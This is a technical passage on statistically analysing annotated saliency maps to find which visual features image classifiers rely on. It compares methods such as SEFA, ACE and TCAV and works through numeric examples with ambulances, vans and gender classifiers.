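An invented example with vehicles shows how large the difference can be. Lights are highlighted in 80 of 100 predicted ambulances and 20 of 100 predicted vans. In both classes, annotators mark a stripe in 75 per cent of the images with highlighted lights and 25 per cent of those without. Stripes then appear in 65 ambulance rows and 35 van rows, which gives a V of 0.30, well above Soilis's cut-off. Yet stripes are equally common in both classes among the images with highlighted lights, and also among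 those without.

Such a test can only account for features in the table. If nobody annotated the shape of the body, an apparent effect of the lights might be due to body shape. If stripes and lights always appeared together, no test on these photographs could separate their effects, and somebody would have to make images with one but not the other.

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that uses a language model to propose attributes a model might rely on, then generates and edits pictures to test them. The paper calls earlier computer-written descriptions of what parts of a network respond to "typically correlational". In one case, the program's first conclusion was that a model recognised teddy bears by educational settings. In new pictures, the highest scores went with a child interacting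 directly, rather than with educational settings in general. Classrooms tend to have children in them, so a presence table would probably have shown an association with both.

When making new images is impractical, a model's mistakes are useful because what the image shows differs from what the model predicts. For example, a van misclassified as an ambulance has the features of a van but the predicted label "ambulance". *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) describes a method that uses only such errors and needs no annotated attributes. It breaks down the network's activations for each misclassified image into concepts, then uses the gradient to find which concepts would have to be weaker or stronger for the model to answer correctly. Concepts that recur across many errors are candidates for unwanted biases, but a person still has to look at example patches to name them.

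### Features that both classes share

Annotators marked something black in 83 per cent of the ambulance images and 75 per cent of the van images. With 150 images in each class, chi-square is about 2.9, below the 3.84 needed for significance, and Soilis gives the V as 0.09. "Black" therefore drops out of the results. In the extreme case, if annotators marked wheels in every image, the wheels column would contain only 1s and could not be associated with anything, even if removing the wheels made the ambulance score fall sharply.

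Soilis compared SEFA with ACE, which does pick up shared features. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduced the method, which needs no annotators. It takes images of one class, such as ambulances, and cuts each into 15, 50 and 80 segments to capture textures, parts and whole objects. It then passes every segment through the network and groups those that produce similar internal values. Each group is a candidate concept, and a separate technique called TCAV scores it.

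TCAV comes from Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. They train a simple linear classifier to separate the network's internal values for examples of a concept from those for random images. The direction that separates the two sets, $v_C$, represents the concept. For an image $x$ with internal values $f(x)$, they calculate whether a small step in that direction would raise the score $h_k$ for class $k$:

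$$S_{C,k}(x) = \nabla h_k\big(f(x)\big) \cdot v_C$$

The TCAV score is the share of images of class $k$ for which $S_{C,k}(x)$ is positive. ACE gave "black" a TCAV score of 1.0 for ambulances, so a small step towards the black segments raised the ambulance score for every ambulance tested. The rise may have been tiny, since the TCAV score depends only on its sign. The van score may have risen as well, since the calculation doesn't involve it.

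Soilis listed four features that ACE reported and SEFA did not:

| Feature | Share of images in each class | TCAV score | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | ambulance 83%, van 75% | 1.0 (ambulance) | 0.09 |
| Tyre | ambulance 64%, van 61% | 0.15 (van) | 0.02 |
| Grey | female 59%, male 68% | 1.0 (male) | 0.08 |
| Grey background | female 22%, male 30% | 0.99 (female) | 0.08 |

(The 68 per cent is from Balayn and colleagues. The thesis has 80 per cent, which looks like a misprint because it would give a V of about 0.23.)

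Soilis attributes the disagreement to the comparison each method makes. SEFA looks for what distinguishes ambulances from vans, while ACE looks for what distinguishes ambulances among the network's 1,000 classes. That explanation fits "black", which could help distinguish road vehicles from, say, fish. But neither number measures reliance, because a TCAV score describes a very small change to the network's internal values and V describes which photographs received which label.

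The tyre's score of 0.15 also needs careful interpretation, because Kim and colleagues test whether a score differs from 0.5 in either direction. A concept can therefore be significant because it lowers the class score. Soilis includes tyres among the five leading van concepts, along with white sky at 0.05 and orange or red letters at 0.01. But a score of 0.01 means that a step towards orange or red letters raised the van score for only 1 per cent of the van images. On this reading, the two methods give consistent results for colour. ACE gave "orange or red" a score of 1.0 for ambulances, and orange is also associated with ambulances in the presence table, with a V of about 0.38.

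ACE also does not name its concepts. Soilis had to look at ten segments per group and decide what they had in common. One group contained bumpers, tyres and vehicle sides, so he recorded only the colour, "black". Ghorbani and colleagues had a similar difficulty. When they asked 30 people to describe groups of segments in one word, an average of 56 per cent chose the most common word or a synonym.

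Balayn and colleagues conclude that their method gives more complete and more useful results than ACE, partly because ACE mostly finds features that both classes share. That is an advantage for someone who wants to know how a model tells two classes apart, but it isn't evidence of greater faithfulness, since nobody knew what the unaltered classifiers relied on. Ghorbani and colleagues ran a more direct check, which has no equivalent for a presence table. They removed the five highest-scoring concepts from images, and the network then mislabelled more than 80 per cent of the images it had classified correctly. Removing concepts in random order reduced accuracy less.

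### How many images are enough

Annotating 300 images took three to five hours, so Soilis wanted to know how few images would be enough. He and his supervisor annotated 800 images for each of four classifiers: one for gender, one for vehicles, one for fish and lobsters, and a version of the fish and lobster classifier that they had trained further to respond to backgrounds. They drew 400 images at random, ran the tests, and used the significant features and their V values as the reference. They then drew samples of 20 to 400 images and checked how closely the results matched the reference. They repeated the procedure ten times.

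About 100 images were enough to recover features with a V of 0.4 or more, and about 300 were enough for those between 0.2 and 0.4. Features below 0.2 were recovered inconsistently even with 400 images. There were many of these weak features, so samples of 400 recovered only about 60 per cent of all the reference features for gender and 80 per cent for the other three classifiers. The V values stabilised with fewer images. Their average error was below 0.10 at 100 images and about 0.05 or less once samples reached 150 to 170 images.

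The chi-square formula largely explains these results. With two classes, chi-square is $N V^2$, so a feature with a V of 0.4 gives about 16 in a sample of 100, far above the threshold of 3.84. A feature with a V of 0.2 gives about 4 and passes roughly half the time, but in a sample of 300 it gives 12 and nearly always passes. The formula also explains why precision fell as Soilis added images. A feature needs a V of at least 0.20 to be significant among 100 images but only 0.10 among 400, so more weak, unstable features pass in larger samples.

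The two accounts of the experiment differ on where the smaller samples came from. According to the thesis, they came from all 800 images, so about half of each sample would also have been in the reference set, which would make the agreement look better than it was. Balayn and colleagues describe drawing them only from the 400 images outside the reference set, which is the fairer test. They report similar numbers, with 300 images needed for a satisfactory set, or 200 if the weaker features don't matter.

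In both versions, the reference is the method's own output on a larger sample, so the experiment tests whether the results are stable but not whether they are true. If the maps tended to highlight sharp edges regardless of what the classifier used, stripes would appear strongly associated with ambulances in the reference and in every sample of 100. The same person's labelling habits would also affect both sets. None of the tasks had more than three classes, and Soilis expects that tens or hundreds of classes would require many more images.

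### Testing a thousand columns at once

At a threshold of 0.05, one unrelated feature in 20 passes. If none of the 1,265 columns in the gender table were related to the predicted label, about $1{,}265 \times 0.05 \approx 63$ would still be expected to pass, or about 197 with the NOT columns included. The real figures may be lower because many combinations are too rare to pass. For example, a feature marked in only three of 300 images has a chi-square of at most about 3.0.

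Neither Soilis nor Balayn and colleagues adjust the threshold for the number of tests, but discarding features with a V of 0.2 or less has a similar effect if the sample is large enough. With 300 images, a V of 0.2 corresponds to a chi-square of 12 and a p-value of about 0.0005, so fewer than one of the 1,265 columns should reach it by chance. With 100 images, the chi-square is only 4, and about 58 columns should reach it by chance.

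The Bonferroni correction, which divides 0.05 by the number of tests, would require a V of about 0.24 with 300 images and 0.41 with 100. An analyst who annotates only 100 images should therefore trust only features with a V above about 0.4, which are also the ones that Soilis found stable with that many images.

False positives and real findings both tend to come in groups because the columns overlap heavily. In one of Soilis's samples, the ten highest-scoring features for gender were "long", "long-hair", "black AND long" and seven other variations on hair length. These amount to one finding, and reporting them as ten would make the evidence look much broader than it is.

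*Statistically Significant Concept-based Explanation of Image Classifiers via Model Knockoffs* (Xu, Fukuchi and colleagues, 2023) limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of unimportant concepts among those selected. For each concept, the method generates an artificial counterpart, a "knockoff", which has the same statistical relationships to the other concepts but is made without using the class labels. It selects a concept only if the concept predicts the label sufficiently better than its knockoff does. With standard ways of learning concepts, this procedure still selected more than 80 per cent of them, because almost every concept had some connection with the label. Xu and colleagues had to change the training so that fewer concepts carried information about the class. The procedure is useful against chance findings, but it doesn't exclude weak associations or features that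 merely accompany the one the model uses.

### Rules and decision trees

Rule mining searches the table for statements such as "stripe AND window → ambulance". It grew out of the analysis of supermarket purchases, and its advantage here is that it finds combinations of three or more features without the analyst having to create a column for each. Soilis ranked the rules by lift, which compares how often a feature set $X$ and a label $Y$ occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

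$$\text{lift}(X \to Y) = \frac{P(X \text{ and } Y)}{P(X)\,P(Y)}$$

In the worked example, 76 of the 84 images with long hair are labeled "female", compared with half of all images, so the lift is $0.905/0.5 \approx 1.81$.

Features that appear only in class $Y$ all have a lift of $1/P(Y)$, however rare they are, so lift can't rank them. In the fish task, the 20 highest-ranked rules all had a lift of 3.19, because the label they predicted accounts for 31 per cent of the images. "Tench body", marked in a quarter of all images, tied with "tench head AND fingers", marked in a tenth. When Soilis kept only rules that applied to at least 20 per cent of the images, nine of the top ten matched the features with the highest V. However, which rare features are excluded then depends on the minimum chosen.

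A decision tree splits the images by one column at a time, choosing the column that best separates the predicted labels of the images in that branch. This partly accounts for overlapping features, because once the tree has split on "stripe", "orange-stripe" adds little. For vehicles, "stripe" had the highest importance (0.30), followed by "emergency light" (0.095), even though "emergency light" was not among the ten features with the highest V. It may help separate the labels of images that "stripe" does not.

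The lower branches are much less reliable because a tree built from a table with 78 columns and 300 rows can easily fit chance patterns in the sample. In the gender task, one branch labelled an image female if it had a highlighted road but no highlighted long hair, ear, background or black area, and only four images matched. Balayn and colleagues recommend using only the first few levels of the tree when there are few annotated images. Soilis used chi-square and V for his remaining experiments.

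## Turning the saliency inside each box into a number

In a presence table, a stripe that is bright red in the heatmap and one that is faintly orange both get a 1. The numeric table keeps the difference by replacing each 1 with the box saliency, a single number that summarises the saliency values inside the annotated region. In Soilis, this number is meant to record how the features in each photograph rank against one another.

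### The SEFA recipe

SEFA averages the SmoothGrad values of all the pixels in a box. For a box $b$ containing $|b|$ pixels, where pixel $p$ has saliency $s_p$, the box saliency is

$$\bar{s}_b = \frac{1}{|b|}\sum_{p \in b} s_p$$

The program enters this mean under the box's element, under each of its attributes and under each element-attribute pair. A combination gets the average of its two features' means, and anything nobody annotated in the photograph gets 0. Suppose an annotator draws one box around an orange stripe, with a mean of 0.30, and another around a black window, with a mean of 0.10. The row for that photograph is then:

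| stripe | orange | orange-stripe | window | black | stripe AND window | emergency light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0 |

The value for a combination doesn't show whether its parts are highlighted equally. A stripe at 0.39 and a window at 0.01 would also give 0.20, although the map barely highlights the window. Using the smaller of the two means would expose the difference. An analyst also needs a rule for names that occur more than once, such as "black" on both a window and a tyre. SEFA has no NOT columns in this table because a missing feature has no pixels to average.

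The ambiguity of 0 is a bigger problem here than in the presence table. A stripe that the annotator left out because it looked dim still has some saliency, perhaps 0.03, but its entry in the table is 0, and any statistic computed from the column includes that 0 as if it had been measured.

### Signs, clipping and rescaling

A gradient map of a colour photograph starts with three signed values per pixel, and software has to turn them into one. Soilis computed his maps with PAIR's *Saliency Methods*, a code library from a Google research group. The library offers two conversions. One adds up the absolute values of the three colour channels, clips the result at a chosen percentile and rescales it to run from 0 to 1. The other adds up the signed values and rescales them to run from −1 to 1, leaving zero where it is. Soilis describes his numeric features as ranging from zero to one, so his box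 means almost certainly come from the first conversion. If $a_p$ is the sum of absolute values at pixel $p$, $m$ is the smallest such sum in the image and $q$ is the value at the chosen percentile, then

$$s_p = \min\left(1,\ \frac{a_p - m}{q - m}\right)$$

Taking absolute values before averaging prevents positive and negative gradients from cancelling. If half the pixels in a box have a gradient of +0.4 and the other half −0.4, the signed mean is 0 and the absolute mean is 0.4. Smilkov and colleagues found that absolute values gave clearer pictures for ImageNet photographs, and suggested that the sign of the gradient in these photographs depends mostly on context. For example, a dark ball on a bright background would have a negative gradient and a white ball on a dark background a positive one. They considered the sign informative for handwritten digits, which are always white in their dataset.

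Some methods produce saliency values whose signs are worth keeping. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the class score backwards through the network and divides it among the pixels, which can receive negative shares. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), boats partly below the horizon received negative relevance because they hid the water. Averaging the absolute values would make those boats look like evidence for the classifier's answer.

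The sign can also disappear earlier, while SmoothGrad averages its noisy copies. The latest version of PAIR's *Saliency Library* (2017) turns on an option called "magnitude" by default. In MONAI, a library for medical images, an option of the same name squares each gradient before adding it to the total. A pixel whose gradient is +0.3 in one noisy copy and −0.3 in the next would normally average to zero, but squaring makes it salient. Two analysts can therefore get different box means from the same classifier, photograph and box, so they need to report this setting.

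Smilkov and colleagues observed that a few pixels have much larger gradients than the rest, and that a map may look almost entirely black unless those values are clipped, meaning capped at a maximum. They found the 99th percentile sufficient as the cap. Without a cap, one pixel 20 times brighter than any other would set the top of the scale, and every other pixel would score 0.05 or less. Clipping also removes any differences among the capped pixels. In a map of 299 by 299 pixels, clipping at the 99th percentile sets about 894 of the 89,401 values to exactly 1.

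Rescaling affects the table most because it makes every value relative to its own image. Suppose a stripe has a raw saliency of 0.02 in two photographs of the same ambulance, and the lowest raw value in each photograph is zero. In the first, the emergency lights have the highest value, 0.10, so the stripe scores 0.2. In the second, the lights are out of the frame and the highest value is 0.04, so the stripe scores 0.5. The stripe's score has more than doubled because of something outside its box. Conversely, if the gradients in one photograph were all ten times those in another, the two rescaled maps would be identical.

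This suits Soilis's purpose, which was to rank features within an image. But the columns of the numeric table are then used to compare values across images. Pfau, Young and colleagues (2019), in *Global Saliency*, warn that such comparisons aren't guaranteed to be valid, because saliency maps are built to compare pixels within one image. They studied classifiers of skin-lesion photographs, which often show surgeons' ink marks beside the lesion. They averaged the saliency over the inked pixels of each photograph, whereas SEFA averages it over all the pixels in a box.

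Pfau and colleagues consider the plain mean usable for maps that satisfy completeness, since the values in each image then add up to the model's confidence. For other maps, they recommend normalising either within each image or across the whole dataset. histox, another code library, has a function that scales the maps for a list of images together, using the largest and smallest values found in any of them. On a shared scale, the two stripes at 0.02 would get the same score. But photographs with large gradients throughout then dominate the column, whatever the reason for those gradients.

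A saliency scale set for one model does not carry over to another. Pfau and colleagues compared two classifiers whose confidence levels were statistically indistinguishable (P = 0.67) and found that their saliency values still followed different distributions (P < 0.0001), even with a method that approximately satisfies completeness. They conclude that each model needs its own normalisation. So if a stripe's saliency averages 0.3 in one network and 0.2 in another, those averages cannot be used to rank the two networks.

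### Mean, sum, maximum, share or ratio

The mean is only one way to summarise the saliency in a box, and a different summary can reverse the ranking of two features. In this invented saliency map of 30 cells, the emergency light occupies cells c and d of row 1, and the stripe fills rows 3 and 4.

| | a | b | c | d | e | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
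| 3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |

All 30 cells add up to 6.4. The two boxes compare as follows:

| Summary | Light (2 cells) | Stripe (12 cells) | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.80 | 0.33 | light |
| Maximum | 0.9 | 0.4 | light |
| Mean inside ÷ mean outside | 4.7 | 2.5 | light |
| Sum | 1.6 | 4.0 | stripe |
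| Share of the image's total | 25% | 62.5% | stripe |

The light has more saliency per cell and the stripe has more in total, so either can correctly be ranked first. An analyst who reports only that "the light is more salient" has left out whether saliency was measured per cell or in total, which determines the ranking.

Summing the saliency inside a region favours large regions. *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation for Explaining Deep Neural Network Decisions* summed heatmap values within each region of a brain atlas, for a network that detects Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, and found that the totals correlated strongly with region size. The researchers therefore also used two other measures, the sum divided by the region's volume and the ratio of a patient's value to the average healthy person's. *Higher performance for women than men in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease detection* also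 divides by volume, because a little relevance spread over a large area may be statistical noise, while a concentrated cluster could mark a real structural change.

That argument makes sense for brain scans, where researchers are looking for small local damage. It is less convincing for a vehicle, whose body shape covers a large area and may matter even if no single part of it is bright. For maps that satisfy completeness, the sum, unlike the mean, is also the part of the output that the method attributes to the region. A sum of plain gradients can't be interpreted this way.

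The mean, in turn, can score large regions too low. *Instance-level quantitative saliency in multiple sclerosis lesion segmentation* (2024) concerns a network that labels every point of a brain scan, so each point in a lesion has its own gradient map. Averaging those maps gave systematically lower values for large lesions, because points far apart in a lesion have little influence on each other. The researchers instead kept the gradient with the largest magnitude at each position, along with its sign. They were combining maps from many outputs rather than pixels within a box, but a box around a whole vehicle has a similar problem, since its few high-saliency parts are averaged with a lot of low-saliency bodywork.

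A maximum avoids this dilution, but it depends on a single pixel, and larger boxes are more likely to contain a bright one. In a map clipped at the 99th percentile, one pixel in 100 has the value 1. If those pixels were scattered at random, a box of 10 pixels would contain at least one about 10 per cent of the time, and a box of 100 pixels about 63 per cent of the time. Most large boxes would therefore have a maximum of 1.

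Shares of the total have a related weakness, because a few extreme pixels can dominate the sum. *Restricting the Flow* (2020) tried the share of saliency inside the object's box as a way to compare saliency methods, and rejected it for this reason. It instead took the $n$ most salient pixels in the image, where $n$ is the number of pixels in the box, and calculated what fraction of them lay in the box. Clipping would also have limited the effect of extreme pixels, but it requires choosing where to clip.

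Pfau and colleagues propose a similar count for the inked area. They compute the fraction of the most salient few per cent of pixels that falls on ink. This fraction depends only on how the pixels rank by saliency, so multiplying the whole map by a constant doesn't change it. But it grows with the size of the region, so an analyst should compare it with the share of the image that the region covers. If a stripe covers 20 per cent of the image and contains 20 per cent of the most salient pixels, those pixels are no more concentrated in the stripe than in the rest of the image.

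Pfau and colleagues tried both this count and the mean. The results looked similar for Grad-CAM but not for a method that multiplies gradients by pixel values. In preliminary tests of whether saliency on ink predicted the model's errors, the latter method combined with the count gave the most consistent results. The choice of summary can therefore affect whether the number is useful, so it is sensible to repeat the analysis with a second summary.

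Ratios compare a region with the rest of the image, which partly removes the effect of an image's overall brightness. *Analyzing Classifiers* (2015) divides the mean relevance of the pixels outside an object's box, $\bar{R}_{\text{out}}$, by the mean for those inside it, $\bar{R}_{\text{in}}$:

$$\mu = \frac{\bar{R}_{\text{out}}}{\bar{R}_{\text{in}}}$$

A high value suggests that the classifier uses a lot of context. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors* uses the same formula but averages only the pixels with positive relevance. This can change the size of the mean as well as its sign. If 10 pixels in a box have a relevance of +0.5 and the other 90 have −0.5, the mean over the positive pixels is 0.5, while the mean over all of them is −0.4.

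The ratio of saliency inside a region to saliency outside it can become very large when the rest of the map is nearly empty. *Do Segmentation Models Understand Vascular Structure?* (2025) compares bright spots in saliency maps of blood vessels with their background. The average strength inside the spots was 109 times higher than outside in one dataset and 356 times higher in the other, with standard deviations of 53.5 and 199. But a program had found the spots by searching the saliency maps for compact bright areas, so the ratios were high partly because of how the spots were chosen. Boxes that people draw around the bright parts of a heatmap have the same bias, which annotators avoid if they draw regions without seeing the map.

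### The size of the box

Soilis remarks that small boxes reach high means more easily, and suggests correcting for size in future work. This is partly because an annotator can fit a small box entirely inside a bright patch, while a large box nearly always includes some dark pixels. In the invented map, drawing the light's box one cell wider on each side and one row deeper gives 8 cells with a sum of 2.0. The mean falls from 0.80 to 0.25, below the stripe's 0.33, although the map has not changed. The sum rises only from 1.6 to 2.0, so it is much less sensitive to loose drawing.

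The box mean understates saliency most for thin, tilted features. The stripe described earlier fills about 13 per cent of its upright box. If every pixel on the stripe had a saliency of 0.6 and the rest of the box had none, the mean would be about 0.08 over the box, compared with 0.6 inside an outline of the stripe. *Analyzing Classifiers* gives the same caveat about aeroplanes photographed during take-off, whose boxes contain a lot of sky.

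Noise adds to the effect. If the values of neighbouring pixels varied independently with standard deviation $\sigma$, the mean of a box with $k$ pixels would vary with standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt{k}$. The mean of a 9-pixel box would vary ten times as much as that of a 900-pixel box, so the smallest boxes would have both the highest and the lowest means. Annotators who box only bright areas keep only the high ones. Soilis's settings probably left more noise in the maps than the settings recommended in the SmoothGrad paper would have. He averaged 10 noisy copies with 5 per cent noise, having seen no meaningful difference in the heatmaps beyond 10 copies.

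One way to correct this is to place many boxes of the same size and shape at random in the same image and record where the real box's mean falls among theirs. Dividing by area again would not help, because the mean already does so. A mean of 0.3 is unusually high if only 2 per cent of the random boxes exceed it, but not if 40 per cent do. The comparison also removes the effect of rescaling each image, since the same rescaling applies to all the boxes.

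### Map resolution and overlapping boxes

The saliency score inside a box cannot capture detail finer than the map's resolution. Grad-CAM's coarse grid gives every feature within a cell much the same value, and methods that hide parts of the picture have the same limitation. In *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020) hide random cells of a grid, run the model on what remains, and average the grids, giving more weight to those that left the detection intact. They mostly used a 16 by 16 grid. On a photograph 640 pixels wide, each cell would be 40 pixels across, so a stripe 10 pixels tall on a door would share its value with the door around it. They also tried 30 by 30 grids, but the maps were more speckled because a finer grid needs more random masks for a good estimate.

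Masking can also give saliency to places that have no effect on the model. *Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* (2022) explains that when a relevant cell and an irrelevant cell are both visible, both get credit for the model's score. Suppose the score is 1 whenever the emergency lights are visible and 0 otherwise, and each cell has a 90 per cent chance of being visible. On average, the lights' cell gets 1 and a cell of empty road gets 0.9. Rescaling the map to start at 0 removes this shared baseline, but road cells still differ by chance because some happen to appear with the lights more often than others. These differences shrink only as the number of masks grows, so a box around a patch of road may still contain some saliency.

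Resolution also affects the annotation. Soilis's photographs of pedestrians were only 75 by 75 pixels, so he enlarged them threefold for the annotators. A box 9 pixels wide on the screen covers 3 pixels of the original, and a drawing error of 3 screen pixels changes the box's width by a third.

Boxes often overlap because some features lie on top of others. Suppose someone adds a "vehicle side" box to the invented map, covering 24 cells in rows 2 to 5. Its saliency sums to 4.4, of which 4.0 comes from the stripe. Its mean is 0.18 with the stripe and 0.03 without it. The vehicle side will therefore seem salient in every photograph where the stripe is salient, even if the rest of the panel is not. The shares also add up to 156 per cent, with 69 per cent for the side, 62.5 per cent for the stripe and 25 per cent for the light. An analyst can assign each pixel only to the smallest box that contains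 it, or report the larger box both with and without the overlap. Neither method helps when two names describe exactly the same pixels, as "orange" and "stripe" do.

### The point-biserial correlation

Once the table holds numbers, chi-square no longer applies, so Soilis switches to the point-biserial correlation. This is the ordinary correlation coefficient between a numeric variable, here the box saliency of a feature, and a variable with two values, here the predicted label:

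$$r = \frac{\sqrt{\dfrac{n_0 n_1}{n}}\,\big(\bar{X}_1 - \bar{X}_0\big)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (X_i - \bar{X})^2}}$$

Of the $n$ images, $n_0$ have one label and $n_1$ have the other. $X_i$ is the column's entry for image $i$, $\bar{X}_0$ and $\bar{X}_1$ are the column's means for the two labels, and $\bar{X}$ is its overall mean. The result ranges from −1 to 1, and its sign shows which label the feature is associated with. The formula handles only two labels, so with three or more classes an analyst would have to test each class against all the others.

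If every annotated box had the same saliency, the column would contain only that number and 0. Multiplying a column by a constant does not change a correlation, so $r$ would be the same as for a column of 1s and 0s, and its absolute value would equal Cramér's V. The numeric table can therefore add information only if box saliency varies between annotated images.

Variation lowers the correlation even if it has nothing to do with the label. Suppose boxes have the same average saliency in both classes, with a standard deviation equal to $c$ times that average, and annotators marked the feature in a share $\bar{p}$ of all images. Then

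$$|r| = \frac{V}{\sqrt{1 + c^2/(1-\bar{p})}}$$

With $c = 1$ and $\bar{p} = 0.2$, a V of 0.40 becomes a correlation of 0.27. Loose boxes, noisy maps and the rescaling of each image all increase $c$. A lower value in the numeric table may therefore reflect measurement noise, and an analyst cannot apply the same cut-off to $r$ and V. Soilis also uses different cut-offs, treating correlations of about 0.15 or less as unreliable, compared with 0.2 for V.

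### The two tables compared

Soilis built both tables from the same annotations, using 300 images per task, and compared the ten highest-ranked features. For the gender classifier, both tables had the same ten features in the same order, with almost identical magnitudes. "Long hair" had a V of 0.50 and a correlation of −0.50, and "short hair" had a V of 0.44 and a correlation of 0.45.

For vehicles, the tables shared seven of the ten features but ranked them differently:

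| Feature | V (rank) | Correlation (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| stripe | 0.51 (1) | 0.29 (4) |
| window AND stripe | 0.49 (2) | 0.33 (3) |
| stripe AND vehicle side | 0.46 (3) | 0.33 (2) |
| stripe AND tyre | 0.44 (5) | 0.34 (1) |
| orange | 0.38 (7) | not in the top ten |

The correlations for the top four features lie between 0.29 and 0.34, which is too close to rank them reliably with 300 images. The three features that dropped out were "orange" and its combinations with "transparent" and "black". More combinations involving stripes replaced them, so an analyst would have drawn much the same conclusion from either table.

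The fish task originally had three classes, so Soilis kept only the lobsters and great white sharks. The tables again shared seven of ten features. "Lobster claw" fell from first place to fifth, and "shark head" rose from joint seventh to first, with a V of 0.62 and a correlation of −0.43. "Shark mouth" came third, though it was not in the presence table's top ten.

Soilis attributes the contrast to the quality of the maps. In the gender task, most saliency values were either above 0.5 or close to zero, so the annotator could draw boxes that contained only bright pixels. The maps for vehicles and fish were noisier and had a wider range of values. He concludes that the numeric table adds information when maps are noisy, and that the presence table is enough when pixels are either bright or dark.

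The experiment supports the second half of that conclusion better than the first. Noise alone could make two tables differ, so a difference between them doesn't show that they contain different amounts of information about the classifier. For example, "Stripe AND hood" has a V of 0.39 and a correlation of only 0.25, yet the average box saliency was about the same in both classes. By the formula above, that drop would require box values with a standard deviation roughly as large as their mean. The scatter may come from differences in what the network responds to, or from box size and rescaling, and Soilis had no independent measure of the classifier's behaviour to tell which.

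### Separating frequency from intensity

Each class mean in the numeric table is a product of two quantities. If annotators marked a feature in a share $f_c$ of the images in class $c$, and its box saliency averaged $\bar{s}_c$ in those images, then

$$\bar{X}_c = f_c \times \bar{s}_c$$

because all the other images contribute 0. Soilis lists class means and frequencies for several features, so dividing one by the other recovers the average intensity where annotators marked the feature. The last column below is such a calculation from his rounded figures, and is correspondingly approximate.

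| Feature | Class | Class mean | Frequency | Mean where annotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| long hair | female | 0.235 | 51% | 0.46 |
| long hair | male | 0.022 | 5% | 0.44 |
| stripe AND hood | ambulance | 0.023 | 34% | 0.07 |
| stripe AND hood | moving van | 0.002 | 3% | 0.07 |
| window AND vehicle side | ambulance | 0.039 | 61% | 0.06 |
| window AND vehicle side | moving van | 0.027 | 31% | 0.09 |
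| shark head | great white shark | 0.021 | 54% | 0.04 |

The class mean for long hair is more than ten times higher for images labelled female. It would be easy to read this as the map highlighting women's hair much more strongly, but the intensity is nearly the same in both classes. A standard way to divide a difference between two products is

$$\bar{X}_1 - \bar{X}_0 = (f_1 - f_0)\,\frac{\bar{s}_1 + \bar{s}_0}{2} + (\bar{s}_1 - \bar{s}_0)\,\frac{f_1 + f_0}{2}$$

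The first term is the part of the difference due to frequency, and the second is the part due to intensity. For long hair, frequency accounts for about 0.207 of the 0.213 difference and intensity for about 0.006. The presence table already showed almost all of this difference, which is why the two tables agreed so closely on gender.

Annotators marked "window AND vehicle side" about twice as often on ambulances as on vans, and the presence table gives it a V of 0.29, above Soilis's cut-off. But where they marked it, it was brighter on vans. The frequency term is about +0.023 and the intensity term about −0.011, so intensity cancels nearly half the difference due to frequency. The correlation is only 0.10, and the feature drops out of the results as not significant. An analyst with only the numeric table would conclude that this feature doesn't distinguish the two classes, although they differ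 in both frequency and intensity, in opposite directions.

The higher intensity on vans could come from rescaling. Ambulances often have a stripe, a cross or emergency lights, and if one of these has very high saliency, it sets the top of the image's scale and lowers the scores of the windows and panels around it. Vans have fewer such features, so the same raw saliency would score higher on a van. Recomputing the box means on a shared scale would test this explanation.

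Absolute brightness does not affect the correlation. "Long AND grey" has class means of 0.149 and 0.006 in the gender task, while "shark head" has 0.021 and 0, yet their correlations are almost the same, at −0.42 and −0.43. Soilis infers that the correlation depends on the relative size of the two means rather than their difference. More exactly, it depends on the difference divided by the spread of the column, so making every shark head ten times brighter would change neither the correlation nor the feature's rank.

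An analyst should therefore report frequency and intensity separately. For each feature and class, the report should give the number of images in which annotators marked the feature, the share of the class those images make up, and the median and spread of box saliency in those images alone. Chi-square and V can then be used to compare the frequencies. A rank test can check whether boxes from one class tend to score higher than boxes from the other, without counting unannotated images as zeros.

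The second comparison will often have little data. If the 300 gender images divide evenly between the labels, the intensity for men with long hair comes from about eight photographs. Annotators marked grey windows only on ambulances, so there is nothing to compare for that feature, although the numeric table still produces a correlation of 0.16.

The order of annotation affects both factors. When the goal is the numeric table, Soilis advises annotators to box every highlighted area, however weak. But annotators who start from the heatmap still leave out the faintest examples because they don't notice them, which raises the average intensity and can hide a difference between classes. Suppose the stripes on ambulances have saliencies spread evenly from 0 to 0.6 and those on vans from 0 to 0.4, and annotators notice only values above 0.2. The true averages are 0.3 and 0.2, a ratio of 1.5, but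 the boxed stripes average 0.4 and 0.3, a ratio of 1.33. Annotators who mark every stripe before seeing a heatmap avoid this, because the program can then measure the faint stripes too.

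## What box saliency can and cannot show about reliance

Suppose an analyst has measured box saliency as well as possible. People outlined the stripes without seeing a heatmap, all the maps share one scale, and the average box saliency for stripes on ambulances is 0.30. The analyst could still make very different claims based on that average. This table lists six, from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | What it needs besides the number |
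|---|---|
| The map is brighter on the stripe than elsewhere in this image | A comparison with other regions of the same size and shape |
| The map is brighter on ambulance stripes than on van stripes | A shared scale, and a decision about which class score to explain |
| A tiny change to these pixels would change the score | A gradient map in its original units |
| The stripe contributed a given share of the score | A map that satisfies completeness, and a baseline that suits the question |
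| Removing the stripe would change the prediction | Knowledge of how the score behaves between the photograph and the edited copy, or a run of the model on that copy |
| The model uses the stripe, rather than its colour, its edges or the panel beside it | Photographs or edits that vary these properties separately |

Claims about where a map is brighter describe only the map, so they would be true even if the map were unrelated to the classifier. Comparing classes also requires choosing which score to explain, and that choice can reverse a ranking.

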